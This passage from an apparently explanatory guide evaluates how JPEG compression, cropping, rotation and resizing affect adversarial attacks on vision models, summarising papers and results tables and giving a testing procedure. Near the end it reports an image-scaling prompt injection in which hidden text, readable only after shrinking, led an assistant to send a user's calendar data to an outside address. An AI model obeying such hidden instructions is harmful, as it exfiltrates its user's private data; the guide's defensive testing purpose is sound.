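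Attackers can handle this by averaging over several quality settings, as in EOT, or by using only broad patterns that survive compression at most settings. The two face-recognition papers use the second approach, which doesn't require knowing the quality setting but rules out some of the changes that would fool the model most.

### What knowing about JPEG is worth

Räber and colleagues measured the difference on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier behind a JPEG step. Each attack used ten PGD steps.

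| What the attacker does | Accuracy at ε = 4/255 | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.30% | 70.30% |
| Attacks the classifier and ignores JPEG | 65.68% | 60.76% |
| Pretends JPEG does nothing when computing gradients | 18.70% | 10.01% |
| Uses a smooth version of JPEG | 8.72% | 5.19% |
| Uses a network trained to imitate JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Tries only to make JPEG distort the image | 68.67% | 64.75% |

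At 4/255, the attacker who ignores JPEG succeeds about 7% of the time, and the one who uses a smooth version of it succeeds about 88% of the time. Räber and colleagues call the first attacker "black-box", but "grey-box" fits better because that attacker has the classifier's gradients and lacks only the defence. A vendor could truthfully report the 65.68% as robust accuracy, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about a determined attacker.

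Ordinary JPEG left the classifier with almost no robustness, and even 8.72% was too high an estimate of its accuracy under attack. When the researchers ran the smooth attack for 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy fell to 0.26% at ε = 4/255 and to 1.44% at ε = 2/255.

The tests also covered compressors that are themselves neural networks. Results for one of these, Hyperprior, show how misleading a white-box test can be. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy was 78.84% when the attack used the compressor's own gradients but only 48.76% when it ignored the compressor, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers worked about equally well. When the attack used the imitation network, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

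A compressor called CRDR did better. At its high-realism setting, it replaces discarded detail, such as leaf texture, with plausible detail. The classifier kept 36.10% accuracy after ten attack steps at 4/255 and 19.22% after 400. Accuracy barely fell between 200 and 400 steps, which supports the researchers' view that the robustness is real. But 19.22% is still too low for a secure product, and CRDR also lowered accuracy on unattacked images to about 62%. Putting CRDR in front of 11 leading adversarially trained models made every one less accurate.

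### Compressing a patch

A patch has no per-pixel budget, which might help it survive compression. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) tested a 32 × 32 pixel patch on the gripper of a simulated robot arm, in view of the camera. Without compression, the patch made the arm fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do.

At compression quality 75 and above, the patch broke between 38% and 100% of tasks in three of the four task groups. Once quality fell to about 50, it broke between 0% and 12%. In the fourth group, which has longer tasks, the attack's success rate levelled off at 16–21%, even at quality 10. Some of these remaining failures may have little to do with the patch's adversarial pattern, because a patch of random pixels broke 8.8% of the long tasks in a separate test without compression.

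Tae and Lee then included JPEG in the patch's optimisation, and attack success at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. They call JPEG a simple mitigation, which is fair for this attack, but the 28.7% comes from only one adaptive attack at one quality setting. In the ImageNet tests, changing the gradient and the number of steps cut accuracy from 18.70% to 0.26%, so a more thorough attack on the robot might also do much better.

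The robot result may overstate how much JPEG would weaken a printed patch. Tae and Lee's objective has no smoothness term like the one Thys and colleagues used, so the robot patch probably contains more fine detail for JPEG to remove. Testers would need to film a patterned T-shirt through the product's own camera before applying the 2% figure to it.

### JPEG, blur and median filtering in face verification

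In a master's thesis from the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) compared JPEG with three other filters. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 square around it. Bit-depth reduction leaves only 16 levels for each colour. Mahmoudifar used 400 pairs of faces, half showing the same person and half two different people, and altered one face in each pair.

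| Filter | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44.25% | 34.00% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 99.50% | 66.50% | 59.25% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.00% | 64.50% | 55.50% |
| Median filter | 99.75% | 59.25% | 50.75% |
| 16 levels per colour | 99.00% | 58.25% | 51.75% |

Mahmoudifar concludes that JPEG offers the best trade-off, while median filtering preserves ordinary accuracy slightly better. That difference in ordinary accuracy is a single pair of faces, with two errors under JPEG and one under median filtering. JPEG's lead over blur under PGD is 15 pairs, which is stronger evidence but not conclusive.

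The first row is 100% because the thesis includes only pairs that the system had matched correctly. On the full test set, the system was right 91.7% of the time. The table leaves out the system's existing mistakes, so it can't show how a filter would affect overall accuracy.

The attack's pixel changes were also very small. The thesis gives ε = 0.010 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.005 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3/255. Even so, PGD got 82.5% of the impostor pairs accepted without a filter, and about 40% of all PGD attacks still worked after JPEG at quality 50. Changes this small are also sensitive to rounding when software saves an image with whole-number pixel values. Testing attacked faces saved as uncompressed files would be a useful extra control.

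None of these attacks accounted for the filters, as Mahmoudifar acknowledges. Blur would be the easiest filter to attack because it is a weighted average, so PGD can use its exact gradient instead of approximating it. The ranking in the table could easily change if the attacker accounted for the filters.

On unattacked faces, the two errors with JPEG compression were both false matches, which are worse than false non-matches at a login screen. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern. But the operating threshold in the thesis was set on uncompressed images and kept fixed, and compression moved the average scores of matching and non-matching pairs slightly closer together, so a product that always compresses its images needs a threshold set on compressed images.

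### What compression costs when nobody attacks

Accuracy losses from compression range from negligible to severe, depending on the quality setting and the task. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, tested ImageNet classifiers at quality 25. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, tested OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that decide where to click on a screenshot, at quality 75.

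| Model | JPEG quality | Uncompressed | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 25 | 67.28% | 54.67% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 25 | 80.10% | 66.29% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), photographs | 25 | 80.00% | 70.66% |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer), photographs | 25 | 78.83% | 68.67% |
| OS-Atlas, screenshots | 75 | 84.20% | 79.25% |
| UGround, screenshots | 75 | 88.29% | 87.50% |

At quality 25, the ResNet-50 classifier lost almost 14 points without any attacker, and the transformers lost around 10 each. That setting is harsh, and few vendors would choose it for a product that has to recognise faces or number plates. But OS-Atlas lost five points at quality 75, a common setting, while UGround lost less than one on the same screenshots. A vendor therefore can't tell from somebody else's results how much accuracy its own model will lose at a given setting.

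Ran and Zhao also attacked the two models, with ε = 16/255. Their untargeted attack made OS-Atlas click in the wrong place 75.07% of the time without compression and 19.61% with it. The rate covers tasks that the model got right on uncompressed screenshots, and JPEG alone makes it fail about 6% of those, so compression itself accounts for part of the 19.61%. The success rate of attacks that steered the click to a chosen place fell by a larger proportion, from 44.86% to 4.55%, presumably because they depend on a more exact change.

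JPEG compression lowers OS-Atlas's accuracy by 5 points on ordinary screenshots and raises it by about 47 points on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, compression is worth using only when more than about one screenshot in ten is under attack. For UGround, the threshold is about one in 60. Both estimates assume that attackers don't adapt to the compression, and Ran and Zhao tested only attacks that didn't.

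### Can compression make an attack stronger?

Evans and colleagues argue that compression can make attacks more damaging. In their main experiments, they compress an image, attack the compressed version, and give the result to the classifier without compressing it again. They report that this does far more damage than attacking the original image, and say that perturbation budgets were "identical across settings".

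Their own list of default settings contradicts this. The ImageNet results give no other budgets, so the defaults presumably apply there.

| | Attack the original | Compress, then attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM budget | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PGD budget | 2/255 (about 0.008) | 0.02 |
| PGD steps | 5 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 accuracy under FGSM | 52.46% | 32.64% |
| ResNet-50 accuracy under PGD | 9.67% | 0.98% |

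The attack on compressed images had twice the FGSM budget, two and a half times the PGD budget and twice as many PGD steps, so it would probably have done more damage even if compression had no effect. The paper also says that the images were similarly distorted, but its distortion score for plain FGSM on ImageNet corresponds to a typical change of about 0.19 per pixel. That is 19 times the listed budget, so either the score or the budget must be wrong.

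The FGSM results on CIFAR-100 conflict too. For a ResNet-18 attacked at ε = 0.03, the text gives 23.4% accuracy and the main table gives 10.03%. Another table lists 10.03% at ε = 0.06. When compression was applied before the attack, accuracy was about 8.5%, so compression lowered accuracy by either about 15 points or less than two.

In some PGD results, the attack was weaker with compression. On CIFAR-100, plain PGD cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.01%, while compressing first left it at 4.73%. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 0.12% and 8.91%. Unequal perturbation budgets may also explain this, since the default for the compressed version is below the 0.03 listed for plain PGD.

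The paper's fairest comparison tests both attacks at the same set of budgets. At ε = 0.02, compressing first lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 42.10% to 38.20% under FGSM and from 28.50% to 22.10% under PGD. Evans and colleagues write that the gap grows with the budget, but in their figures for FGSM it shrinks from 3.9 points at 0.02 to 0.7 points at 0.08. Compression alone also lowers accuracy, which could account for a gap of a few points. The same problem affects their tests on adversarially trained models. The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench fell from 41.24% under plain PGD to 36.74% when they compressed first, but the table doesn't include its accuracy under compression without an attack.

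Their explanation is that compression shrinks the region around an image in which the classifier gives the right answer. To measure this, they moved 100 images in many small steps along two directions, compressed each result and checked the label. The share of correct labels fell as quality dropped. But this procedure changes the image before compressing it, while the attack it is meant to explain compresses the image first.

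The paper's short proof also has a gap, because it presents a guaranteed minimum amount of robustness as a maximum. Suppose the correct label leads by 2 points and each unit of change to the input can reduce that lead by at most 4 points. An attacker then needs a change of at least 0.5 to erase the lead, and may need a larger one.

There is much stronger evidence that the order of compression and attack matters. On CIFAR-100, FGSM cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.26% to 23.38%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.86%. When the researchers compressed the images before attacking them, accuracy was 8.46%. The simplest explanation is that JPEG can remove only changes that are already in the image when it runs.

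Compression can help an attacker even when it comes last, as it did in Sitawarin and colleagues' untargeted tests at quality 60. The rounding example shows one way this could happen, since a change of 4 to a well-chosen coefficient reaches the model as a change of 10. The classifier may also have been less confident on compressed images even before the attack.

### Who can change an image after compression?

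A security camera compresses whatever an attacker puts in the scene. Hardly anyone can change the picture after that, because doing so requires access to the network or the computer that runs the model.

Upload services are more exposed because the attacker makes the last change to the file, unless the server compresses it again. Someone submitting a selfie can compress the photograph, alter the result and save it in a lossless format such as PNG. If the service accepts only JPEG files, the attacker can directly choose the whole numbers that the file stores, and the server will decode them into almost exactly the intended picture.

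Many platforms recompress uploads. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* reports a test in which researchers uploaded adversarial images to Facebook, downloaded them and read the JPEG quantization steps from the files. Facebook had compressed most of them at quality 92. This is mild compression, with steps in the standard table of about 3 for average brightness and 16 for the finest detail. A tester can use the same method on any product that lets users download stored images, although the file shows only the most recent compression.

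Phishing pages fall in between. An attacker can put an altered logo on the page as a file of any quality, but the detector takes its own screenshot. If the detector compresses the screenshot before analysing it, that compression is applied after the attacker's changes. If it passes the raw pixels to the model, the logo reaches the model unchanged, apart from any resizing.

### Video

Most security cameras send video in formats such as H.264 or H.265 instead of a series of JPEG files. Like JPEG, these formats convert blocks into frequencies and round the values, but they predict most blocks from neighbouring areas or other frames and store only the differences. Many encoders also round more coarsely when a scene gets busy, to stay within a data limit. The same patch might therefore come through clearly in an empty corridor but lose much of its detail when a crowd walks past.

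A JPEG quality sweep is a poor substitute for the camera's own video. A tester should record the patch at the data rate the customer will use, in both quiet and busy scenes, and film the same scenes without the patch as a control.

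## What do cropping, rotation and resizing do?

Cropping, rotation and resizing move the contents of an image, while compression changes pixel values in place. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions often stops working once it moves. Several defences rely on this, but attackers who knew about them broke the best-known ones. The same operations can also help an attacker. Rotating a photograph by 20 degrees is enough to make some classifiers fail, and shrinking an image can reveal a second picture hidden inside it.

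What a tester should measure depends on who chooses the transformation:

| Who chooses it | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The product or its installer, the same way every time | The software shrinks every frame to 640 pixels wide | Clean accuracy, and attacks that allow for this step |
| The product, at random, to disrupt attacks | The server shifts each uploaded selfie by a few random pixels | Robust accuracy under an attack that averages over the random choices |
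| The attacker | Someone uploads a selfie turned by 17 degrees | Accuracy at the worst permitted angle for each image |

A 10-degree rotation could belong in any of these rows, because it might come from a crooked camera mount, a defence that rotates the image, or a person tilting their head.

### Why moving a perturbation can break it

In the four-pixel person detector from earlier, FGSM changed the pixels by −0.03, +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, which lowered the score by 0.054. Suppose those changes shift along by one pixel, with the last one moving to the first pixel. Each change is now multiplied by a weight with the opposite sign from before, so together they raise the score by 0.054.

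Real networks recognise objects in many positions because their training images show objects in many positions. Ordinary PGD fits the perturbation to only one position, so any success in other positions is due to chance.

Resizing an image by a single pixel can be enough to disrupt an attack. When software stretches an image from 330 to 331 pixels wide, the new pixels drift out of line with the old ones, and near the middle of the image each new pixel falls halfway between two old ones. Its value is roughly their average, so if the attack raised one by 8/255 and lowered the other by 8/255, the changes cancel.

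*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested resizing on 500 photographs that the Inception-v3 classifier had labelled correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, cut accuracy to 2.6%, and resizing the attacked images by one pixel raised it to 97.8%. Under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with ε = 10/255, resizing raised accuracy only from 36.4% to 51.0%.

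Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to many-step attacks overfitting to one network. The search for a minimal change probably matters too, because almost any disturbance can undo a change that only just works. PGD uses its full budget, so 97.8% is a poor guide to how well a one-pixel resize would work against PGD.

Moving a patch usually weakens it less, because its designers optimise it over many random positions, sizes and angles, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This protects the patch only within the ranges they used, so one optimised for tilts of up to 20 degrees may well fail at 45.

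### When a crop removes the patch or the object

Many classifiers receive only the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. This crop discards 23% of the area. A patch in the discarded border can't affect the model, so a test that places patches there will overstate the model's robustness.

The crop also discards a knife at the edge of a baggage scan, so the product misses it whether or not anybody attacks the product. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy both fall, but the attack success rate doesn't count these misses because it excludes images that the product gets wrong without an attack.

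Some products crop around whatever a detector finds, which gives an attacker some influence over the crop. The number-plate rim described earlier worked partly by influencing the crop. A tester should save the cropped images and check that they contain both the object and the patch.

### Random crops as a defence

Guo, Rana and colleagues made one of the first serious attempts to use cropping as a defence in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017). They took 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from each 224 × 224 photograph, enlarged each crop to full size, and averaged the classifier's 30 predictions. The attacker knew the classifier, a ResNet-50, but not the defence.

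Without a defence, three of the four attacks tested fooled the classifier on nearly every image, and the fourth, FGSM, succeeded 80–90% of the time. With the crops, the classifier got 40–60% of the attacked images right, against a ceiling of 76%, its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers concluded that attacks are sensitive to the position and scale of the perturbation.

Cropping had an advantage over the other defences in this experiment because the classifier's original training had included random crops. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment in which they trained a network for each defence and let the attacker use that network to build new images. The attacker still didn't know about the transformation. The table compares cropping with two more elaborate defences. Total variation minimisation keeps a random set of pixels and rebuilds the simplest picture that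 fits them. Quilting rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean photographs.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation minimisation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.41% | 66.29% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 49.52% | 31.37% | 39.55% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.89% | 40.99% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 44.92% | 44.69% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.06% | 48.41% | 30.51% |

The cropping network kept about two thirds of its accuracy under iterative FGSM, an attack closely related to PGD. On ordinary photographs, it was more than ten percentage points less accurate than the undefended classifier, which is a large loss for a product that is rarely attacked.

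A further problem in baggage scanning is that small crops would make the model miss a small knife in a corner of the image, for the same reason that they block an adversarial patch there. Each 90 × 90 crop covers only 16% of the image. If every crop position is equally likely, a 32-pixel patch in a corner touches fewer than two of the 30 crops on average, so the other crops outvote it.

### Random resizing and padding

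Xie and colleagues' defence keeps the whole picture. It resizes a 299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a black 331-pixel square. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary images. On 5,000 photographs that all four test networks had classified correctly, accuracy with the random step was between 97.3% and 99.3%. Xie and colleagues also combined the defence with an adversarially trained network and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. That network alone would have come 56th.

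They tested three attackers with increasing knowledge of the defence. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3:

| What the attacker does | FGSM, ε = 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the random step | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Attacks one fixed size and position | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Attacks 21 fixed combinations at once | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

Attacking 21 of the 12,528 combinations, less than 0.2%, cut accuracy under Carlini–Wagner by a third. That should have been a warning, because it suggested that attacking more combinations would work better. Xie and colleagues considered attacking all of them but dismissed the idea as "computationally impossible".

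### How attackers broke both defences

Athalye and colleagues used EOT with a few new random combinations of size and position at each step, rather than every combination at once. A sample is enough because similar sizes and positions tend to have similar gradients. Changing the sample at each step keeps the attack from overfitting to one fixed set.

Their attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, defended by random resizing and padding, from 32.8% to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image all ten times. The 32.8% matches Xie and colleagues' result for FGSM with a perturbation of 10/255. The new attack used a smaller perturbation, about 8/255.

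They broke random cropping in the same way. For total variation minimisation and quilting, they also needed BPDA. The strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences had kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests at the smallest budget, 1% of the image's L2 size, and the new attack reduced this to 0%. The paper's text equates that budget with a typical change of 0.05 per pixel, but its results table gives 0.005. The smaller figure must be right for ordinary photographs, because 1% of a typical pixel value of 0.5 is 0.005.

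Requiring ten failures out of ten favours the defender. Random defences can give an attacker extra chances, because submitting the same file again produces a new draw. Suppose a face matcher wrongly accepts an altered selfie in 10% of draws. If the draws are independent, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting in. A tester should therefore report the success rate for one attempt and for as many attempts as the product allows.

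### Adding more random transformations

One response was to make the randomness harder for attackers to average over. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence from 2019, draws on ten groups of transformations, including zooming, swirling, added noise, colour changes and JPEG compression. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT picks a random set for each image and applies them in random order with random settings.

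BaRT's designers claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. That ratio means little without the baseline. If adversarial training scored 2%, for example, BaRT would score only 48%. They had tested the defence with an attack that combined EOT and BPDA, which nominally followed the recommendations of Athalye and colleagues. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that the BPDA stand-in used in that test didn't approximate the transformations well enough to guide the attack. A stronger attack with the exact gradients showed that the original figures were too high.

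The mistake is easy to avoid for geometric changes. Standard methods of rotating and resizing take weighted averages of pixels, as blurring does, and cropping is even simpler, so PGD can use the exact gradients of all three. If a vendor's evaluation used an approximation for any of these steps, a buyer should ask why.

### Rotation and shifting as an attack

An attacker can also leave the pixel values alone and simply turn or shift the picture. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's width and height. They compared four ways of choosing the rotation and shift:

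| How the attacker chooses | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random choice | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient steps (200) | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Worst on a grid of 775 choices | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The grid search fooled the ImageNet classifier on 59% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, and the CIFAR-10 classifier on 97%. The search needs only the product's final answer. Ten random tries already lower accuracy substantially, whereas label-only pixel attacks often take hundreds or thousands of queries.

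Gradient attacks did worse than ten random tries. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss rises and falls many times as the picture turns, so an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck at a low peak. With pixel attacks, the same result would suggest gradient masking. A rotation attack has only three numbers to choose (the angle and two shifts), so searching all their combinations is practical. A tester who runs only a gradient attack will greatly overstate robustness to rotation.

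The ImageNet classifier's accuracy under the grid search still fell to 15.38% when the researchers added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, so missing corners don't explain the failures. How the software fills the empty corners does matter. A network trained with black corners did much worse when the test filled them with mirrored pixels, and vice versa.

Adversarial training against small pixel changes didn't help much either. Under the grid search, the CIFAR-10 network trained that way classified 6.02% of images correctly. A similar network for handwritten digits got 1.20% right, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary one. Combining rotation with PGD reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the two attacks' separate effects. A vendor's RobustBench score is therefore almost no guide to how well its product works when a camera is tilted.

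Training on rotated images worked better, but the gain depended on how those images were chosen. On ImageNet, adding random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under the grid search by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised accuracy under the grid search to 52.76% without reducing ordinary accuracy, although training took about six times as long. Taking a majority vote over several randomly moved copies raised the best result to 56%. Random transformations therefore seem to help against rotation, although they failed as a defence against PGD.

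### What geometric changes cost on ordinary images

Only the "one random choice" row measures something like normal use, where nobody is looking for the worst angle. The ImageNet classifier lost 12.6 points in that row. It lost 2.7 points from shifts alone and 8.1 from rotations alone. The CIFAR-10 classifier lost 4.1 points from shifts and 17.3 from rotations. Rotation caused the larger loss in both cases, probably because the training images already included random crops but few tilted scenes.

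These results come from classifiers of the late 2010s, tested on photographs in which the main object is usually upright and near the centre. They don't carry over directly to detectors or face matchers. A face-verification product usually finds the eyes and turns the face upright before comparing it, so a tilt of 20 degrees may have almost no effect unless that step fails. Bags go through a scanner at every angle, so a well-trained baggage detector should already cope with rotation, but a number-plate reader on a steep road may not.

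Newer models can still make mistakes on rotated images. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026), a master's thesis at Hofstra University, reports that rotating a photograph changed the output of Gemma-3, a model that describes images in words. In one case, the model described a person as an animal. The thesis relies on case studies of a few images, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

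Mithila also reports that training another model, LLaVA, on 24 examples made its descriptions fully consistent across angles. Consistent descriptions can still be wrong, and 24 examples are very few. Before relying on such an easy fix, a buyer would want to see the model's accuracy on hundreds of new images, at each angle the camera might have.

### Pictures that appear when an image shrinks

Resizing can weaken a perturbation, but it can also make an attack possible. In an image-scaling attack, an attacker alters a large picture so that it looks normal at full size but turns into a different picture when the product shrinks it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced the attack and showed that it caused errors in several commercial cloud services, even when the researchers didn't know how those services resized images.

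The attack works because many resizing methods ignore most of the original pixels. Suppose software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by nearest-neighbour scaling. It keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block and discards the other 15. If all 16 have a brightness of 200 and the attacker sets the kept pixel to 0, the block still looks fairly bright at full size, but the shrunken image gets a black pixel. By setting the kept pixel in every block, the attacker can make the shrunken image show any picture they like.

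Sampling preserves a repeating pattern only if it takes more than two samples per repeat. With fewer, a fine pattern can turn into a different, coarse one, an effect signal engineers call aliasing. The usual safeguard is to smooth the image before sampling, so that every original pixel contributes to the result.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much of an image a resizing method uses:

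share of pixels used ≤ (kernel width / scaling ratio)²

The kernel width is the number of original pixels, in each direction, that contribute to one new pixel. The scaling ratio is the old width divided by the new one. The formula gives these upper limits:

| Method | Kernel width | Shrinking 4 times | Shrinking 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear, fixed kernel | 2 | 25% | 4% |
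| Bicubic, fixed kernel | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| Area | Same as the ratio | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can lower the share by uploading a larger image. Software libraries implement the same scaling method differently, so its name isn't enough to judge the risk. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed kernels for bilinear and bicubic scaling, while Pillow widened the kernel as the ratio grew.

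The researchers then asked 36 people to look at attack images at full size. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the images were more than five times too large. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always spotted the hidden picture.

A hidden image needs to escape human notice only if somebody looks at the full-size version. If an identity check is fully automatic, an impostor gains nothing by hiding one face inside another, because they could upload the second face openly. The attack is more useful when a reviewer sees the full-size selfie and the matcher receives the small one. The same attack could in principle work against phishing detection, since the victim sees the page at full size while the detector may analyse a shrunken screenshot.

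Cameras are harder to attack because the attacker would have to control individual pixels through a lens. Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, carried an image-scaling attack through a camera's image processing, but they did it by altering the raw sensor data, and someone with that much access to a camera has simpler options.

### Does safer resizing solve the problem?

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which replaces each block of pixels with its plain average. In the 4 × 4 example, one black pixel and 15 pixels with a brightness of 200 average to 187.5, so the hidden black pixel only makes the resized image slightly darker at that point.

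They also designed attacks against area scaling. These still made the classifier process the hidden picture every time, but they had to change about half the pixels in most images, and the hidden picture was always visible at full size. Area scaling therefore protects a product only if a person or another check would notice the damage.

Their other remedy finds the pixels that the resizing method will use and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours. With this filter, the classifier recovered its original answer on at least 99.6% of attacked images, and accuracy on untouched images barely changed. The filter began to fail only when an adaptive attacker could rewrite about 40% of the pixels around each sampled point, and rewriting 20% already left obvious traces.

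*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) treats the resizing step and the model as one target, and reaches a less encouraging conclusion. Its label-only attack got past most existing scaling defences and also worked on a commercial image-analysis service. This is compatible with the finding of Quiring and colleagues, because they tested whether an entire hidden picture could survive resizing, while an ordinary adversarial example needs only a small change to survive. If an attacker brightens all 16 pixels in a block by 8/255, their average also rises by 8/255. Area scaling passes that change to the model, so a vendor that uses it still has to test for adversarial examples.

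Detection may help against the original attack. Quiring, Müller and Rieck report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that they could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole shrunken image, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

idw's *Computer Scientists at TU Braunschweig Develop Defence Against Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) reported that, as of August 2020, the *Adversarial Preprocessing* team knew of no real image-scaling attacks. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how security researchers later used the method on AI assistants, with images whose hidden text became readable only after the system shrank them. In one demonstration, an assistant followed the hidden instructions and sent a user's private calendar data to an outside address. The attack also required a setting that let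 the assistant act without asking the user.

Trail of Bits argues against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method. It advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users what the model receives. This seems right for an assistant, because a few readable words can do harm and the user may only glance at the picture. A security camera usually can't avoid shrinking images, because its sensor produces larger frames than the model accepts. Area scaling is a sensible default for cameras if it doesn't blur away faces or license plates that the model has to recognize.

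A tester can work out which resizing method a product uses without relying on the vendor. Trail of Bits identified resizing methods by submitting checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and looking at the distortions in the results. If a product lets users download the shrunken image, one fine checkerboard may be enough to show whether it smooths before sampling. An even grey suggests that it does, while broad bands or a solid black square show that it is skipping pixels.

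## How should the test be run and reported?

A robustness test is easiest to interpret when each stage supplies what the next one needs. A tester can't design a sensible attack without knowing the pipeline, or say how much damage an attack did without knowing how the product handles ordinary images. This order works for most products, although a phishing detector has no camera to test and a sealed camera may allow no white-box stage:

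1. Write down the threat model, the operating threshold and the result that would count as a pass.
2. Record the product's real pipeline, in order, with version numbers.
3. Measure clean accuracy under each transformation.
4. Run FGSM, then PGD, then adaptive attacks.
5. Run black-box attacks through the product's normal interface.
6. Run physical trials if the attacker can reach the scene.
7. Repeat the test after updates.

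### Before the first attack

Testers should set the detection threshold before the test, because someone who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any camera pass. Suppose a yard camera raises two false alarms a night at a threshold of 0.5 and forty at 0.3. If an attack lowers an intruder's score from 0.62 to 0.35, the camera misses him at 0.5 and detects him at 0.3. A vendor could report the result at 0.3, even though no customer would run the camera with forty false alarms a night.

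The tester then needs a faithful copy of the pipeline. Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, points out that a white-box attack must reproduce the model's resizing, normalisation and data types accurately, or it will compute the wrong gradients. Normalisation, which rescales pixel values to the range the model expects, can also shrink the perturbation budget unnoticed. One common setting divides red values by 0.229. If the tester applies ε = 8/255 after that step, the original red values can change by only 1.8/255, and the tester will report a larger budget than the attack used.

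To check the copy, the tester can send fifty ordinary files through both the copy and the product and compare the scores. If the scores differ by more than rounding, the copy is missing something.

### Ordinary images, then attacks

Testers should measure clean accuracy under each transformation separately and under the whole chain, because the number of images the product gets right in each condition is the baseline for measuring attack success in that condition. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) automates much of this work. Its *v1.0.0* release notes list 27 ways to alter an image, including cropping, rotation, scaling, blur, noise, haze and water droplets, along with tools for trying a range of settings. JPEG compression isn't on the list, so the tester has to add it, and this version handles only still images.

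The tester next runs FGSM, as a quick check of the code, and PGD. Once the PGD result passes the checks for a weak attack, the tester moves on to adaptive attacks.

Testers can easily skip the adaptive stage by accident. HEART is a library for testing the robustness of the US Department of Defense's vision models. In its tutorial *How to Create Defenses*, a PGD attack reduces the number of aerial photographs a classifier gets right from nine out of 12 to four. After adversarial training, the classifier gets seven of the same attacked images right. When the tutorial rebuilds the attack on the retrained classifier, the number falls back to four, so the training gave no measurable protection against a fresh attack, even though the classifier had trained on the 12 photographs used to test it.

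HEART's *DoD Tutorial* applies JPEG compression at quality 25 to images before they reach an object detector, which raises the detector's mAP under attack from 0.085 to 0.274. The attack doesn't account for the compression because, according to the tutorial, gradients don't pass through it, but BPDA was designed for this problem. The published code also runs PGD for only one step of 0.01, so it can use at most a third of its stated budget of 0.03. The tutorial then tries what it calls an adaptive patch attack, but the code builds the patch on the undefended detector instead of optimising it against the defence. These are teaching examples, and HEART warns that defended models remain vulnerable, but a tester who copies the code into a product test will still get robustness scores that are too high.

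Black-box attacks are worth running even when testers have full access to the model. They can expose masked gradients, and they show what an outsider could achieve with a realistic number of queries. Physical trials should use the product's own camera and the patch controls described earlier, and should count alarms as well as detections.

The tester should also record processing time throughout. HEART's *Attack Types* describes overflow attacks, which make a detector report so many objects that it slows down or runs out of memory. A camera that takes four seconds to process each frame may miss an intruder even if all its boxes are correct.

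### After an update

Rerunning saved attack images is a quick first check of an updated product. The update has probably made something worse if the product is now fooled by images that used to fail. If images that used to fool it no longer do, the update may only have shifted the model enough to break the old perturbations, as happened with HEART's retrained classifier, so the tester has to rebuild the attack before reporting an improvement.

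### A worked results table

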